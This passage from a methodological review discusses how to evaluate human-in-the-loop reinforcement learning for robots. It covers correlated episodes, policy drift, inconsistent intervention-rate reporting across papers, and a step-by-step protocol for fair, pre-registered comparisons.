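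Counting steps instead of episodes doesn't solve this problem. A hundred episodes of 300 steps contain 30,000 steps, but they aren't independent, because consecutive steps share the same table, lighting and often the same mistake. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of simulated factory tasks, has a similar problem because each job starts from the state the previous job left. It recommends treating the whole run as the statistical unit or allowing for the dependence between jobs.

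The loss of information can be large. If $m$ jobs in a run have a correlation of $r$ with one another, $n$ jobs are worth about

$$\frac{n}{1 + (m-1)r}$$

independent ones. With ten runs of 30 jobs and a correlation of 0.1, the 300 jobs are worth about 77. If all of them are clean, the upper bound is about 4%, not 1%.

Training also breaks the assumption that the risk stays the same, because every update changes the policy. Suppose a robot completes 9,900 episodes with no risk, and then an update gives it a 2% chance of hitting someone in each episode. There is still about a 13% chance that it hits nobody in the next 100 episodes. The team would then have 10,000 clean episodes and might claim a risk below 0.03%, when the current policy's risk is at least 66 times that limit.

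The bound can still describe the average risk over past episodes, but not the risk in the next one. This matters because an agent that is still learning can forget a danger, as the Pong agent of Saunders and colleagues did.

Testing a frozen policy gives a bound only for that policy, in conditions like those of the test. For safety during training, a team has to rely on safeguards that work whatever the policy does, such as a limit on the arm's force, and use the violation log to check them.

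### The same baseline in two papers

Intervention rates vary widely even between papers from the same laboratory. Deng, Gao and colleagues compared HIL-SERL, which relies on an operator, with their automatic takeover system, UniIntervene. Lin and colleagues later published figures for both systems and for UniIntervene++. The two papers share three authors, and both teams used a UR7e arm with the same kind of 3D mouse. The table shows the percentage of steps under human control on the three tasks that appear in both papers.

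| Task | HIL-SERL, UniIntervene paper | HIL-SERL, UniIntervene++ paper | UniIntervene, its own paper | UniIntervene, UniIntervene++ paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a tube | 30.2 | 39.65 | 15.8 | 15.80 |
| Wiping a whiteboard | 30.5 | 63.11 | 10.9 | 10.90 |
| Folding a towel | 49.8 | 76.57 | 24.1 | 32.30 |

HIL-SERL's intervention rate (IR) for wiping the whiteboard more than doubled from one paper to the other, although its success rate was 85% in both. The UniIntervene paper counts only human interventions in IR, while the UniIntervene++ paper also counts automatic ones. This difference doesn't explain the increase, because only people intervene in HIL-SERL and both papers measure the share of training steps they control.

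The operators may have behaved differently in the two papers. Neither says who they were or how long they waited before helping a stuck robot. The whiteboard task may also have differed, since only the UniIntervene paper states what counted as success.

The length of training could also matter. Suppose a person controls 80% of the steps in the first half hour and 10% after that. The average is 45% for a one-hour run and 27.5% for a two-hour run, even with the same robot and operator. The papers don't give enough detail to tell which explanation is right.

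UniIntervene's own rates for the tube and the whiteboard are identical in both papers. Lin and colleagues probably reused them, because new measurements would be unlikely to match both exactly. They evidently retested success, since the tube result changed from 70% of 20 episodes to 73.33% of 60. The towel figure also changed, so they can't have reused everything.

If the later paper reused the whiteboard figure, it compares an old measurement of UniIntervene with a new one of HIL-SERL. UniIntervene then seems to cut human control by 83%, compared with 64% in its own paper. This hardly affects the case for UniIntervene++, which needed human control for only 0.01% of the whiteboard steps, far below either figure for HIL-SERL.

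Relative percentages can also make a gain look larger than it is. Deng, Gao and colleagues report that UniIntervene improved average success by 8.6%. This is a relative increase, as the rate rose from 81% to 88%, or 7 percentage points.

HIL-SERL's results vary even more between laboratories. *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2026) used it as the baseline for a method called PACT and tested it on five tasks with a different robot arm.

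| Study that tested HIL-SERL | Average success | Human control during training |
|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | 100% | Fell to 0% by the end |
| Lin and colleagues | 83.67% | 54.03% on average |
| Deng, Gao and colleagues | 81% | 34.3% on average |
| Deng, Lin and colleagues | 66.7% | 59.4% on average |
| PACT study | 58.0% | 47.1% on average |
| *ReF-HIL* | 5% | Published as a curve |

The tasks, robots and training times differ, so these results don't contradict one another. For the same reason, a team can't compare a new method tested in its own laboratory with a baseline from another paper. The rates in the last column also aren't all the same measure, and a rate that falls to 0% by the end of a run may have averaged 30% over the whole run.

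*ReF-HIL* and Luo and colleagues also calculate a rate for each episode and then average the rates, which gives short episodes as much weight as long ones. If a person controls 30 steps of a 300-step episode and 45 steps of a 50-step episode, the two rates average 50%, but the person controlled 21% of all the steps.

### A fair comparison

A team that wants to know whether a new method saves human time without causing more harm could proceed as follows.

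1. Write down what counts as success and as a violation before training. Kress-Gazit and colleagues recall watching a robot pour ice into a sink, put the cup on the table and tip it over. Two of them called this a failure and one called it a success.
2. Give each method the same prior data and the same budget of total human minutes. A method that needs fewer new demonstrations can spend the time it saves on supervision.
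3. Recruit several operators and have each of them use every method, with half starting with the new one and half with the old one. Otherwise the method that comes second benefits from the operator's practice. Give everyone the same rule for when to take over.
4. Train each method several times from the beginning, and treat each run as one result.
5. Freeze the policies and test them without help, from the same starting positions. Alternate between the policies, and don't tell the evaluator which one is running.
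6. Report violations during training, violations during testing and success as three separate results. A combined score could hide an injury behind a few extra successes.
7. Decide in advance when training and testing will stop, and include runs that ended early because of an accident.

The budget covers the method's whole cost. If an operator runs out of minutes halfway through training, the team tests the policy as it is at that point.

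The stopping rule matters because a team that keeps testing until it likes the result will eventually get a good result by chance. Liu and colleagues compared AutoSERL with HIL-SERL by the shortest training time that gave 100% success. This measure is practical, but it can depend on how often a team tests. A policy that fails once in 50 attempts on average has a 36% chance of a perfect score over 50 episodes. If the team tests five such policies during training, there is about a 90% chance that at least one gets a perfect score. Fixing the test times in advance and retesting the chosen policy would reduce this problem.

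The same applies when comparing two finished policies. If they are equally good and a team checks for a significant difference at the 5% level after each of five equal batches of trials, it will find one about 14% of the time. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test called STEP that allows repeated checks. The team chooses the acceptable error rate and the maximum number of trials beforehand. After each pair of trials, it uses STEP to decide whether to declare one policy better or continue. If the evidence is still too weak at the maximum, the team makes no decision.

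STEP needed up to 32% fewer trials than earlier methods with the same protection against false results. *Beyond Binary Success* (2026) extends this kind of test to measures other than success and failure, such as partial scores. Both policies have to stay fixed during the test. A stopping rule for comparing performance doesn't cover stopping for safety. If the robot injures someone, the team should stop at once, however few trials it has completed.

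### Which standards already do this

None of the standards and benchmarks discussed here covers the whole procedure. The recommendations of Kress-Gazit and colleagues for testing finished policies come closest. They call for criteria written in advance, matched starting positions, blind alternating tests and a checklist with a question about collisions. In their pancake-flipping example, one policy succeeded in 11 of 17 attempts but collided with something in two, while another succeeded in only 4 of 23 and never collided. Their recommendations don't cover human time or accidents during training.

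*Res-HIL* (2026) is a good example of how to compare training methods. It trained each policy three times, tested all methods from the same 50 starting positions at fixed intervals, and used one rule for human takeovers. It also reports that 100 demonstrations took 30 to 60 minutes, depending on the task. *HiFun* (2026) lists the time for human demonstrations, automatic data collection and online training separately, which makes it easier to see where a method saves time.

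Some studies also use enough operators to show whether a result depends on one person. Teegavarapu and colleagues checked their main findings about takeovers separately for each of their eight participants. In *BlenDAgger* (2026), 14 people with little robot experience tried two ways of correcting a robot, in a balanced order. They also completed a standard workload questionnaire, which can pick up differences in tiredness that minutes alone wouldn't show.

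Studies can also report harm separately. *Leveraging Human-In-The-Loop Demonstrations in Reinforcement Learning for Digital Twin-Driven Robot Flexibility* lists how many of 3,000 episodes involved contact with a wall or obstacle, alongside the success rates, for six training runs per method. However, the study had only one operator.

Simulated benchmarks make it easier to run many trials, but the usual number may still be too small. *RoboLab* (2026) runs ten episodes per task, which gives a margin of error of about ±30 percentage points when a policy succeeds half the time. It recommends at least 100 episodes for conclusions about a single task. *HolidayFactory 1.0* has the right statistical unit, but nobody has yet compared policies on its seven tasks, so it is unknown how many runs a reliable comparison would take.
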